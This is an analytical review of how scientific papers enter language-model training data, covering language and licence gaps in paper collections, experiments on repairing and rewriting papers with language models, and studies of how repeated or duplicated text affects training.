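A ratio of 1 means that authors cite papers in their own language no more than that language's share of papers would predict. More than a quarter of the references in Indonesian papers are to other Indonesian papers, so the ratio for Indonesian is above nine even when we divide by its 2023 share (0.25 ÷ 0.0269). The 98.89% figure is also somewhat inflated, because the databases more often lack reference lists for papers in other languages.

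English is least dominant in the social sciences and humanities, where its share is 91.3% in the preprint of the study and 89.9% in the journal version, according to Research Information's *English dominance in scholarly publishing declines, new languages gain ground*. Both figures exceed the 85.5% for all fields in 2023, although the field group with the lowest share should fall below the overall figure. The field figures appear to cover the whole period since 1990, including earlier years when English was more dominant. The databases may also be worse at assigning fields to papers in other languages.

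In French-language social science and humanities journals, the median share of references to English documents is barely above half. *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (2019) also concludes that national languages play an essential role in these fields. A sociology paper in French or Indonesian is more likely to be missing from the collections because both its field and its language are thinly covered.

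### Paywalls and licences

Paywalls exclude the most papers, and *S2ORC* has open full text for only a tenth of its records. Free papers can also be hard to collect, partly because large publishers often restrict automated downloads, as Foppiano and colleagues note.

Leaving out paywalled papers may make a collection more multilingual. Of the PDFs that Foppiano and colleagues obtained, 22.9% were in languages other than English, most often Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, compared with 14.5% of all publications in 2023 in the count by Pradier and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams identified languages differently, but a difference is plausible because Indonesia now publishes more open-access journals than any other country and Latin America has built its own journal platforms. An English-only filter would undo any such gain in language coverage.

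Builders who want a collection that anyone may reuse and share have to select papers by licence. The Common Pile includes papers under CC BY, which requires only credit to the author; CC BY-SA, which also requires adaptations to carry the same licence; and CC0, which waives all conditions. It excludes papers whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptations.

arXiv shows how much this can remove. All of its papers are free to read, but their authors choose the licence, and Baack and colleagues report that about 15% chose one that the Common Pile accepts. The finished collection contains 321,336 full arXiv papers and 2,538,935 abstracts, so it has full text for 12.7%. For the other 2.2 million papers, it has the abstract, which arXiv releases under CC0, but no derivations or results tables. This may be one reason why physics and mathematics make up so little of the openly licensed papers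 in the table above. The superconducting-film paper from earlier would lose its preprint this way if its authors had picked a more restrictive licence, although the journal version could still enter under CC BY.

Licence records are often missing or wrong, and dataset builders disagree about how to handle this. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex as a source for the Common Pile because they did not trust its licence information. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, accepted much the same licences but took about two thirds of their scientific text through OpenAlex. Their science collection has 19.2 million documents, against 10.7 million in the Common Pile's three main sources of full papers, though some of that difference comes from theses and from papers in languages other than English. Excluding OpenAlex leaves out many papers whose authors agreed to reuse,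 but using it may include some whose authors did not.

Licences don't limit developers who accept any PDF that is free to read, as Ai2 did for *Olmo 3*. Licences therefore explain gaps in openly licensed collections much better than gaps in commercial models.

### Language filters and unreadable scripts

The multilingual version of *SciLaD* has 35.3 million publications, and the curated English version has 11.0 million. If 22.9% of the documents were in other languages, the English-only filter removed only 7 to 8 million, or about a third of the difference. Quality rules, deduplication and a minimum confidence score for language detection account for the rest.

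Filtering by confidence score also hides some of the damage from poor extraction. Foppiano and colleagues removed every document whose language was detected with less than 80% confidence, partly to get rid of text with broken character encoding or failed OCR. Garbled text would fail this test whether it was Japanese or English, so a badly extracted Japanese paper can disappear without being counted as Japanese.

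Poor text extraction from other scripts is the hardest cause of these gaps to quantify, and no study described here gives a usable figure for scientific papers. Langlais and colleagues write that most tools work poorly outside English. They cite a 2022 audit of multilingual datasets, which found that many had less than 50% usable text and 15 had none. That audit covered general text, so it is only weak evidence about journals. Poor tools can also lead dataset builders to exclude other languages deliberately, as Lo and colleagues did with *S2ORC*.

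Counting in tokens makes some of these languages look better covered than they are. Langlais and colleagues' tokenizer uses about 1.5 tokens per English word, 3.0 per Greek word and 4.9 per Armenian word. Greek therefore makes up 0.57% of the tokens in Common Corpus but 0.35% of the words.

### What new collections add

Common Corpus is the largest openly licensed attempt to go beyond English, with about two trillion tokens. Its science part has 281 billion tokens, and nearly 85% of the documents in that part are in English, about the same as the English share of publications in 2023. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a web crawl dataset, and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. Where both cover the same site, FineWeb often has only the web page with a paper's abstract, while Common Corpus has the PDF.

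Common Corpus's main addition for science is separate sets of French, Spanish and German research, with 47.0, 16.5 and 7.8 billion tokens respectively. Together they make up a quarter of its science tokens. The choice of languages reflects where the builders work more than what researchers publish. Pleias, the company behind the collection, is in Paris and had support from the French Ministry of Culture. The French set provides 17% of the science tokens, though French accounts for about 1% of recent publications. The set may include some English papers from French repositories, but the imbalance is still large. Indonesian has more than twice as many recent publications as French but no science set. All of Common Corpus, including Wikipedia and government documents, contains 4.4 billion tokens of Indonesian and 2.2 billion of Chinese.

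The Common Pile's builders chose to focus on English, so it does not fill the gap in other languages. It does add many papers with carefully checked licences, and open-access books and textbooks that other collections often lack.

Foppiano and colleagues found papers through their DOIs, so a journal without DOIs could not enter that way. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* can include such a journal because it starts from whatever PDFs Common Crawl has found. It has more than three trillion tokens in over a thousand languages, but it mixes papers with manuals and government reports, so anyone who wants the regional research in it would first have to separate that research from the rest.

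Regional repositories have already done that sorting. SciELO (since 1998) and Redalyc (since 2003) support Latin American journals across all disciplines. Collecting papers directly from them would avoid depending on Crossref and bring in more social science. Precedents for this approach include *Africa-Papers* and the BigScience project, which included papers from HAL, the French national repository, in the training data of its multilingual model Bloom.

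Machine translation could also increase the amount of scientific text in other languages. Kleidermacher and Zou had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translate six papers from different disciplines into 28 languages. The model wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about each English original and answered them using only the translation. It answered an average of 95.9% correctly, ranging from 91.7% for Tamil to 98.0% for Swedish, compared with 97.3% when it used the originals. Since the same model wrote the questions, translated the papers and took the test, the scores may not reflect errors that a human expert would notice. In a separate survey, most of 15 scientists who read their own papers in translation found the content accurate but complained about technical terms or unnatural phrasing.

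Translating a collection's English papers into Tamil adds Tamil text but no new findings. English-only collections would gain findings from translated Indonesian or Portuguese papers, but builders would first have to collect the originals.

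## Training experiments on cleaned and rewritten papers

In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without Darwin-Science, their collection of scientific books and papers, to measure what scientific text adds. They found that the text added almost nothing to the models' scores after ordinary extraction and filtering, but helped once language models had repaired it and rewritten the papers. A revised account, *SciPedia* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026 and adds several checks.

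### How the experiment worked

Qin and colleagues first trained two models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, because an existing model might already have been trained on the same papers, which would have hidden their effect. They used web pages, code and mathematics as training text, with no collection of papers or books.

After 930 billion tokens, two copies of each model continued pretraining for another 600 billion tokens. One copy stayed on the old mix of 80.2% web pages, 11.2% code and 8.5% mathematics. The other trained on half old mix and half scientific text, with about 100 billion tokens from books and 200 billion from papers. The other settings were the same, so any difference in scores should come from the scientific text.

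Qin and colleagues overstate it when they describe the starting models as having no exposure to science. They sorted the web pages by discipline but don't mention removing pages about medicine or physics. The experiment therefore measures what books and papers add to a model that has already learned some science from the web. Most developers also start with such a model.

### Filtering, repair and rewriting

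*Data Darwinism* divides data processing into ten levels, from downloading files (level 0) to simulating whole worlds as a source of text (level 9). The experiment uses the first six, which fall into three stages:

- **Extraction and filtering (levels 0 to 3).** A vision model converts scanned PDFs to text. Rules and a small classifier then discard copies, very short files, garbled text, advertisements and anything not in English.
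- **Repair (level 4).** GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, removes clutter and mends damaged text in passages of about 256 tokens. Its instructions forbid changes to the technical content.
- **Rewriting (level 5).** Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrites the papers in passages of 1,024 tokens. It spells out skipped steps, explains technical terms and adds examples and analogies. Books skip this stage, because in pilot studies rewriting mostly gave textbooks redundant explanations.

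Qin and colleagues report in *SciPedia* that the filter for foreign-language text discarded 24% of the documents that reached it, while the filter for garbled text discarded 0.1% of those that reached it.

Rewriting makes papers much longer. Repaired papers average 8,172 tokens and rewritten ones 20,465. Judging by the totals, most papers seem to be in the collection twice, once repaired and once rewritten. A language model wrote the 440 billion tokens of rewritten papers, which are nearly half of the collection's 900 billion.

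One published example comes from a particle physics paper about an experiment that produced pairs of tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. The passage lists the rules for choosing which collisions to analyse. Text extraction had already lost the units and the name of one particle.

| Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| Divide each event into two halves using the thrust axis | Adds that this axis is the direction that best follows the flow of particles, like the axis of a pencil |
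| A track must pass within "1.5" and "2.5" of the beam spot | Gives the limits as 1.5 mm and 2.5 mm, and adds that they exclude particles from later decays |
| Reject the event if the signal track is a charged kaon | Adds that this removes other events that could look like the signal |
| Keep pairs of pions with a combined mass between 0.488 and 0.508 | Adds the unit, GeV/c², and explains that the range centres on a particle called the ρ⁰ |

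A student would probably find the new version easier to follow. The last row contains an error, discussed at the end of this section.

### What the models gained

The 3-billion-parameter model trained on filtered but otherwise raw scientific text scored about the same as the copy that kept training on the old data mix, even on a test that Qin and colleagues built from scientific books and papers. Repairing the text raised the average score by 0.38 points, and both repairing and rewriting it raised the score by 1.36 points.

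The main comparison used fully processed text and both models. The table shows each model's final lead over its copy trained on the old mix.

| Tests | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 tests | +2.12 | +2.95 |
| 8 public tests of general ability | +2.25 | +2.34 |
| 11 public tests of science, medicine and mathematics | +1.40 | +2.41 |
| The team's own questions from books | +5.53 | +6.16 |
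| The team's own questions from papers | +5.66 | +10.64 |

The average gains on the team's own questions are 5.60 and 8.40 points. These questions account for about a quarter of the overall gain, and without them the average gains fall to 1.76 and 2.38 points.

The second and third rows are recalculated from the individual test scores, because the group averages that Qin and colleagues report do not match those scores. For the larger model, they report gains of 4.36 points on science and 1.35 on general ability, and they conclude that scientific text helps most on scientific tests. The individual scores do not support this, because the larger model gained about equally on both groups of tests and the smaller one gained more on general ability.

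Results also vary across individual tests. Both models made one of their largest gains, 4.73 and 6.08 points, on BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks. The larger model gained 7.03 points on medical exam questions but lost 1.38 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and neither model improved on MATH, a set of competition problems. The content of the "scientific" half may partly explain these results. Medicine accounts for 39% of the tokens in the papers, more than any other field, and 59% of the book text comes from the humanities and social sciences.

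The small differences should be treated with caution because Qin and colleagues do not report repeating any run. Their figures for similar comparisons are also inconsistent. If raw text adds nothing and full processing adds 1.36 points, the smaller model should finish 1.36 points ahead in the main comparison, but it finished 2.12 ahead. A side experiment with the same starting point and the same two mixes found a lead of only 0.98. The side experiments may have used an earlier version of the data, but neither account of the work explains the difference.

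With that much variation, the 0.38-point gain from repair could be due to chance. The gain from rewriting is more convincing because it appeared more than once. Compared with using repaired versions of the same papers, rewriting by Qwen3-235B added 1.27 points and rewriting by GPT-OSS-120B added 0.75.

In the same side experiment, the scientific mix also helped a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It gained 0.76 points, not far below the 0.98 gained by the model at an earlier stage of training. Average scores across all tests peaked when science made up half of the mix, but scores on the team's own questions kept rising as that share increased to 100%.

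### The learnability gap

Qin and colleagues use the term "learnability gap" to describe how little a model gains from training on raw scientific text, given how much information the text contains. They attribute the gap to the way experts write for each other. A paper may state that a result "follows" and leave out five lines of algebra, or use a term without defining it because its readers learned it years earlier. A model trained on the paper then sees the conclusion without the reasoning that leads to it.

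Some evidence fits this explanation. Qin and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath, an earlier project in which training on raw arXiv papers did not notably improve scores on mathematics tests and sometimes lowered them. The rewritten version also gave better results with fewer than half as many papers. At the average lengths given above, 200 billion tokens hold about 24 million repaired papers but only 10 million rewritten ones.

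However, the rewriting model may also have added knowledge of its own. Training a small model on text from a larger one passes on some of what the larger one learned, which is called distillation. Qwen3-235B was given only 1,024 tokens of a paper at a time, so if a passage used a term without defining it, the explanation had to come from the model's weights. The model was instructed to work strictly within the passage and not to invent definitions, but also to "go beyond the text" and link each idea to the wider field. Qin and colleagues chose the rewriter with the help of model judges, which were instructed to give bonus points for useful added knowledge.

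Qwen3-235B outperformed GPT-OSS-120B as a rewriter by 0.52 points. This lead could come from distillation, if Qwen3-235B has more knowledge to pass on, or simply from clearer explanations. In *SciPedia*, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two effects.

A control with ordinary web pages would help, but the study does not include one. The possible combinations are:

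| | Without rewriting | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Baseline | Not tested |
| Scientific text | About the same as the baseline | +1.36 points, with only the papers rewritten |

If rewritten web pages raised scores by a similar amount, the gain would come from the rewriting, and papers would have no special value as raw material. The large improvement on general reasoning makes this a serious possibility. Qin and colleagues left out the machine-written part of their web collection to keep the baseline simple. That made the effect of adding science easier to measure, but the two mixes then differed in both subject and style.

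*SciPedia* also compares its collection with Proof-Pile-2, an older collection of mathematical and scientific text. After 160 billion tokens, the models trained on the new collection were ahead by 0.78 and 1.08 points. Qin and colleagues take this as support for their processing method, but the two collections also cover different subjects. Proof-Pile-2 concentrates on mathematics, so a collection rich in medicine has an advantage on medical tests.

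### Who wrote the test

The team's own test also deserves scrutiny because it shows by far the largest gains. Qwen3-32B, a smaller relative of the rewriting model, wrote seven-option multiple-choice questions from books and papers that the team had kept out of training. The same model then checked that each question made sense on its own and that the source text supported the answer. The full set has 150,000 questions, and the experiments used 1,500 from books and 1,500 from papers. Qin and colleagues found errors in about 3% of the questions they inspected by hand.

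Models from one family may use similar wording and tend to explain the same kinds of facts. Training on text from one Qwen model could therefore help a model answer questions written by another. This could explain the whole 0.52-point difference between the two rewriters. That difference is an average over 21 tests, so a lead of about 5.5 points on each of the two in-house tests, and none on the other 19, would produce it.

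Two results suggest that similarity between models of the same family does not explain all of the gains. Rewriting by GPT-OSS-120B, which comes from a different company, also raised the average. The smaller model gained almost as much on questions from books as on questions from papers, although no Qwen model had rewritten the books. However, the larger model gained much more on questions from papers than on questions from books, which would be expected if the rewriting style helped. A set of questions written by human specialists would settle the matter.

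The test also leaves out much of what a paper contains. The question writer was told to focus on general knowledge of the field and avoid methods and results specific to the source, and all the questions came from documents the models had never seen. A model trained on raw papers could therefore have learned many individual findings from them without scoring any higher. The lack of improvement from raw text is good evidence about general knowledge, but weak evidence about whether models remember particular results.

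### Gains without rewriting

Hugging Face obtained better results from PDFs with much lighter processing. To build *FinePDFs*, it removed about two thirds of the files through filtering and deduplication but did not use a language model to rewrite the rest. It then trained models with 1.67 billion parameters from scratch on 36 billion tokens from different collections. *FinePDFs* alone performed about as well as the filtered web pages used to train one of Hugging Face's own models. A suitable mix of the two did better than either and beat Nemotron-CC v2, one of the strongest public web collections.

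These results seem to contradict the learnability gap, but the experiments differ. *FinePDFs* is only partly scientific, and its most common English sources include an archive of horse-racing results as well as arXiv. Hugging Face also started with untrained models, while Qin and colleagues started with models that had already processed 930 billion tokens of other text. Hugging Face combined its test results by ranking the collections, which identifies the best one but not whether it led by as much as two points.

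The PDFs that helped most were educational ones, which narrows the gap between the two studies' results. Hugging Face built a smaller collection, FinePDFs-Edu, from the 10% of documents that a classifier rated most useful for teaching. It outperformed Nemotron-CC v2 without any web pages mixed in, and a mix that included it did best of all. The classifier's instructions favoured material for primary and grade school and marked down overly advanced concepts, so it would have rejected most research papers.

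Hugging Face also tried a classifier that rated advanced academic research highest. Models trained on the text it selected were barely better than those trained on unfiltered text, and stricter versions of the filter made them worse. Both teams found that explanatory text raises scores on standard tests. Hugging Face selected documents that already explained their subject, and Qin and colleagues had a model add explanations to documents that lacked them.

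In both studies, clean text also mattered less than one might expect. When Hugging Face kept only the documents with the cleanest extraction, scores hardly changed. This is consistent with the small gain from repair in the other study and the comparable results for Grobid and olmOCR text.

These conclusions also depend on the choice of tests. Hugging Face acknowledges that none of its tests covers graduate or expert knowledge, which may be why the filter for advanced research did so poorly. In another comparison, deleting every table gave the best scores, but only two of the tests required reading tables. Deleting them would have removed most of the numerical results in the scientific papers, so Hugging Face was sensible to keep the tables and clean the broken ones.

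A side experiment by Qin and colleagues offers weak evidence that scientific text can help without rewriting. They varied the balance of books and papers while keeping science at half of the mix. The version with only books, which no model had rewritten, scored 33.93, and the version with only papers scored 33.82. Both are more than half a point above the 33.27 that the old mix scored in the main comparison. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that the problem lies mainly with papers, which explain less as they go than books do.

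The *Olmo 3* project offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Ai2 searched for the best mix of training data, and the resulting mix included a substantial share of science PDFs that no model had rewritten. This suggests that the PDFs were useful alongside other text, but the search compared whole mixes, so it does not show how much the PDFs added.

### Errors from repair and rewriting

In the tau example, the rewriting model wrongly identified the particle as a ρ⁰. A combined mass between 0.488 and 0.508 GeV/c² fits the neutral kaon, at about 0.498, while the ρ⁰ has a mass of about 0.775. The original passage also requires the pair of pions to appear at a measurable distance from the collision. Neutral kaons can travel that far before they decay, but a ρ⁰ decays almost at once. Nothing in the passage supports the choice of millimetres. Qin and colleagues list the added units and particle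 names among the improvements, so they missed the mistake in an example they had picked for publication.

Rewriting can also preserve an error and make it look more authoritative. In another published example, the original text gives the equation for ordinary diffusion with a plus sign where there should be a minus. The rewritten version explains the terms around the equation and calls it the standard diffusion equation, but keeps the wrong sign.

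In other cases the rewriting model corrects its source. *SciPedia* includes a proof about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces in which one step concludes that a certain number is an eigenvalue, although the preceding argument rules this out. The rewritten proof replaces the step with a valid one. The correction improves the training text, but it is also clear evidence that the model used knowledge from outside the passage, although it had been instructed to preserve the source's logical arguments.

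Repair carries a different risk because it can hide missing content. In one scanned mathematics paper, text recognition had reduced most of the formulas to scattered symbols, and GPT-OSS-120B turned the remains into complete sentences. In the repaired version, a theorem states that there is a unique process "satisfying the required condition", but the condition is missing. Qin and colleagues describe this as a cautious way to handle text too damaged to recover. Deleting the passage might have been better for training, because a filter can recognise scattered symbols much more easily than a fluent sentence with no content.

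The automatic checks during repair would not catch such cases. They detect malformed output and endless repetition, and keep the original passage when either occurs. A document passes if at least 95% of its passages have neither problem, even if the repaired text is inaccurate.

The two accounts include only one measurement of accuracy, and its sample is small. For *SciPedia*, Qin and colleagues had two language models grade 60 rewritten passages from 20 papers against a ten-point checklist that covered missing content, invented content and technical accuracy. The average grades were 9.2 and 9.1 out of 10. Human experts also reviewed examples while the team was designing the method, but the team reports no error rate from that review.

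Those grades are hard to turn into an error rate because a passage could lose a point for a harmless omission or for naming the wrong particle. The sample is also too small to rule out a serious problem, since even 60 error-free passages would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 5%. The collection contains 21.5 million rewritten papers, or about 170 million passages. If 1% of the passages contained an error, the training text would include about 1.7 million wrong passages, written in the same confident, patient style as the correct ones.

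Outside researchers could estimate the error rate much more accurately. Qin and colleagues have released 250 billion tokens of papers rewritten by Qwen3-235B and another 164 billion rewritten by GPT-OSS-120B. They included only openly licensed or public-domain work, so the originals should be available for comparison. If specialists checked 400 randomly chosen passages and found errors in 5%, the true rate would probably be within about two percentage points of that figure.

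## Training experiments on repeated text

Developers delete duplicates from their training data and then train on their best sources several times. Ai2, for example, removed near-duplicates from its science PDFs but trained on the average arXiv paper more than twice. Both practices are years old. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an early open model, describes a single pass over the training text as standard practice and deduplication as common, but notes that OpenAI had given extra weight to the better parts of GPT-3's training data.

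Both habits can be sensible, because the effect of repetition depends on how many times a document appears, what share of the training text consists of repeats, and how large the model is.

### Early experiments

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, compared three models with 1.5 billion weights. The first was trained on the original C4, a large collection of web pages, the second on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and the third on C4 without any string of 50 tokens that occurred more than once. Both kinds of deduplication made the models less likely to memorise passages (reproduce them word for word).

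*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three models and confirmed the result. Models that memorise text can leak private or copyrighted material, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* treats this as sufficient reason to deduplicate, even if doing so does not improve the loss.

Two later studies measured the effect on loss and seemed to disagree. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) drew 10% of the training tokens from a small set of repeated documents. The models became worse at predicting new text, and the damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) repeated the whole collection evenly and found that up to about four passes were almost as useful as the same amount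 of new text.

The results are compatible because the second design repeats every document equally, so four passes over the whole collection don't change any document's share of the training data. Repeating only a few documents a thousand times makes them a large part of that data.

Further passes over a whole collection can still lower the loss, with diminishing returns. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 146 million weights on only 100 million tokens, its loss was lowest after 59 passes. Deduplicating the text first did not change the best number of passes.

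### Repeating a tenth of the text

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) returned to the design in which only a tenth of the tokens are repeats. Hernandez and colleagues had trained small and large models on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more text than usual for their size and the large ones too little. Chudnovsky and colleagues instead scaled the amount of text with model size, using 20 tokens per weight in their main runs. The text came from educational web pages that had already been deduplicated.

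The largest model had 344 million weights and trained on 6.9 billion tokens. Of these, 6.2 billion came from documents that appeared once and 0.69 billion from repeated documents. The researchers kept these amounts fixed and varied only the number of repeats. Repeating text ten times required a pool of 69 million tokens, while repeating it 3,000 times required only 230,000.

The loss on new text was highest when a pool of roughly 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. Repeating a larger pool fewer times or a smaller pool more times raised the loss less. Across 25 combinations of model size and training length, the worst setting raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%.

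Such percentages are hard to interpret, so Chudnovsky and colleagues convert them into compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. They ask how much compute a clean run, without repeats, would need to reach the same loss:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − (compute a clean run needs ÷ compute actually used)

A value of zero means that the repeats did no harm, and a value of 0.5 means that they wasted half of the compute. To find what a clean run needs, the researchers fitted a curve to six clean runs:

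loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^−0.317

where C is the compute, estimated as 6 × weights × tokens. For the largest model, C is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations and the curve gives a clean loss of 2.93. The loss at the worst setting was about 3.01, which a clean run would reach with 67% of the compute. The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 0.33. An increase of less than 3% in the loss costs a third of the compute because the curve is so flat at this point that even large amounts of extra compute lower the loss only slightly.

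The harm from repetition was smaller for smaller models, at 0.19 for one with 34 million weights. That model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same pattern in a much simpler model, a linear regression with some of the relevant information hidden. Each example then deviates from the fitted line in a way the regression can't explain. The deviations of r different examples partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to r. With r copies of one example, the deviations are identical, so the variance grows in proportion to r², and the regression starts to fit a chance deviation as if it were a general pattern.

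Repeating a large pool of examples a few times does little harm because no example gains much extra weight. Repeating a tiny pool also does limited harm, because the regression can fit those few examples closely without distorting everything else. The harm is greatest for pools of intermediate size, where the repeated examples have a strong influence and are too numerous to fit without that distortion. This explanation is plausible for language models too, though the regression leaves out most of how they work.

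In the fitted curves, the size of the most damaging pool of repeated data grows as compute to the power 0.93, slightly slower than compute itself, although the abstract states that it grows faster. The pool does grow faster than the training text. In this design, a model with ten times as many weights trains on ten times as many tokens and uses a hundred times the compute, while the most damaging pool becomes about 70 times larger.

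The number of repeats that harms a model most therefore falls as models grow. If the trend continued, a model with 7 billion weights would do worst at about eight repeats and one with 32 billion at about two. This could matter a great deal for scientific papers, because a training set could realistically contain two or eight copies of a paper, but not 155. However, a model with 7 billion weights is twenty times larger than any in the study, and beyond about 60 billion weights the formula gives less than one appearance per document, which is impossible. The trend must change at some model size, but nobody has measured which.

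The peak at an intermediate number of repeats is better established than the figure of 33%. It appeared across model sizes and training lengths, although the researchers trained each model only once. The 33% depends on a three-parameter curve fitted to six points. Repeated text made up 10% of the training data in every run, so the experiments can't show how much damage a share of 1% or 2% would do.

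### When a translation acts like a copy

Deduplication based on shared wording can't find semantic duplicates, which are documents with the same meaning in different words or another language. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that such documents behave more like exact copies as models become more capable.

Their evidence comes from gradients. A document's gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's loss on that document. If two documents have similar gradients, training on either one changes the model in much the same way.

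The researchers took 1,000 web documents and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three had random characters swapped, random words deleted or every other letter capitalised. The researchers then compared the gradient of each original with the gradients of its altered versions and of unrelated English documents.

In weaker models, the gradient for an English document was often no more similar to the gradient for its translation than to that for an unrelated English text, because gradients mostly reflected language and spelling. In stronger models, altered versions consistently had gradients more similar to the original's than unrelated documents did. This similarity grew during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps. Kazdan and colleagues did not test same-language paraphrases, although their theory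 includes them.

They use this to derive an effective sample size, the number of independent documents that would give the model an equally reliable signal. Suppose a model trains on n documents drawn at random from K equally common meanings. The variance of a single document's gradient is σ², and the correlation between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning is ρ. They assume that the gradients of documents with different meanings are uncorrelated.

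1. If all n documents were independent, the variance of their average gradient would be σ²/n.
2. Two randomly chosen documents have the same meaning with probability 1/K, so an average pair has a covariance of ρσ²/K.
3. Each document forms a pair with n − 1 others. Adding these pairs raises the variance of the average to (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).
4. A set of independent documents has the same variance if its size is

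effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With a million documents and 100,000 meanings, each meaning occurs about ten times. The divisor is about 2 for a weak model with ρ = 0.1 and about 10 for a strong model with ρ = 0.9, which gives effective sample sizes of about 500,000 and 100,000. By this measure, the same collection is worth a fifth as much to the stronger model.

The formula measures noise in the gradients and is a poor guide to how many facts a collection contains. When some meanings are more common than others, Kazdan and colleagues replace K with one divided by the chance that two random documents share a meaning. Suppose copies of one document make up 1% of a million documents and all the others are different. The replacement for K is then about 10,000, and the effective sample size falls to about 10,000, even though the collection contains 990,000 other documents.

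The researchers also trained models of 34 to 344 million weights on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Models of this size barely recognise translations as equivalent, so exact copies stood in for semantic duplicates. The researchers describe exact copies as a worst case. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but they raised the loss more as model size increased.

These runs are weak evidence about translations. The largest model was trained on ten times as many tokens as the smallest, so each document in a given pool was repeated about ten times as often, and that alone would increase the damage. Kazdan and colleagues attribute part of the increase to larger models' greater sensitivity to meaning. But identical documents have identical gradients in any model, so this sensitivity can't explain the results of runs with exact copies. Larger models' greater capacity to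 memorise is a more likely cause.

Another analysis suggests that semantic duplicates become much more common in very large collections. The researchers converted about 190 million web documents into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to a million documents, this similarity followed a smooth trend as the sample grew. Beyond ten million, it rose much faster than that trend. In a collection written by a language model, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

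Darwin-Science probably contains many semantic duplicates, because most of its papers seem to appear in both repaired and rewritten form. Yet the rewritten versions raised test scores. Two documents with the same findings can contain different amounts of explanation, and a measure based on average similarity does not capture that difference. Semantic duplicates may therefore waste some training but still be worth keeping.

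### How often to repeat a scarce subject

Developers often have too little high-quality text on a subject to fill the share of training they want to give it. They can repeat the text or use general web text instead. Two studies from the second half of 2026 looked for the best number of passes over the scarce text.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text. In each run they repeated text from one subject one to seven times and filled the rest of a fixed token budget with web pages that appeared only once. Loss on new text from the same subject was lowest with five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text.

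The limit for Wikipedia was much lower in a second comparison, where the researchers fixed the share of Wikipedia text in the mix, so each extra pass left room for fewer different articles. Two passes raised the loss slightly, and more than two raised it sharply. Four passes over a quarter of the mathematics text raised the loss only slightly.

A developer who already has every available encyclopedia article can repeat them three or four times instead of adding more web pages. A developer who can still collect new articles should do so before making more than two passes over the existing ones. In both subjects shown in detail, more varied text always gave a lower loss than repeated text.

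Li and colleagues found that subjects with more predictable text, measured by lower loss, tolerated more passes. The correlation between loss and the number of passes tolerated was strong (−0.94), but it was based on only four kinds of text. They explain that repeats help a model learn regular patterns but also make it fit accidental details, which are fewer in predictable text.

The numbers of passes may be slightly too high for ordinary training. Li and colleagues mostly kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end. When the researchers lowered it too, the damage began after fewer passes, and the earlier they started lowering it, the fewer passes it took.

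Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, come closest to testing the effect of repeating scientific papers. One of their collections was a 100-million-token sample of the Common Pile's biomedical papers, and another consisted of court decisions. In each run, one collection made up 80% of the training text and web pages made up the rest, so more passes also meant longer training. The table shows which of seven options, from 4 to 48 passes, gave the lowest loss. The last column is calculated from the model sizes and the length of the best run on papers.

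| Model size | Best passes, biomedical papers | Best passes, court decisions | Training tokens per weight, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 | 174 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 | 82 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 | 25 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 | 2 |

The largest model's loss on new biomedical papers was 2.34 after 8 passes, 3.19 after 16 and 5.72 after 48. A developer who found the best number of passes for an 80-million-weight model and reused it for the largest would have doubled the training compute and ended up with a much worse model.

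These results appear to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found that larger models tolerate slightly more passes, but Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, while Wang and Kanamori kept the pool at 100 million tokens. When Li and colleagues also held the amount of training data fixed, their larger models did best with fewer passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when a whole collection was repeated, the harm from repetition rose faster than the number of repeats, and most steeply for large models with little text.

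A fixed pool is the more realistic assumption for small research fields, since the number of philosophy papers doesn't increase when a developer builds a larger model. The Common Pile's main source contains 28,000 philosophy papers. If they average about 6,000 tokens each, as papers do in the English collection of Foppiano and colleagues, they total roughly 170 million tokens, not much more than the pool in the experiment. The best number of passes over a small field's papers probably falls as models grow.

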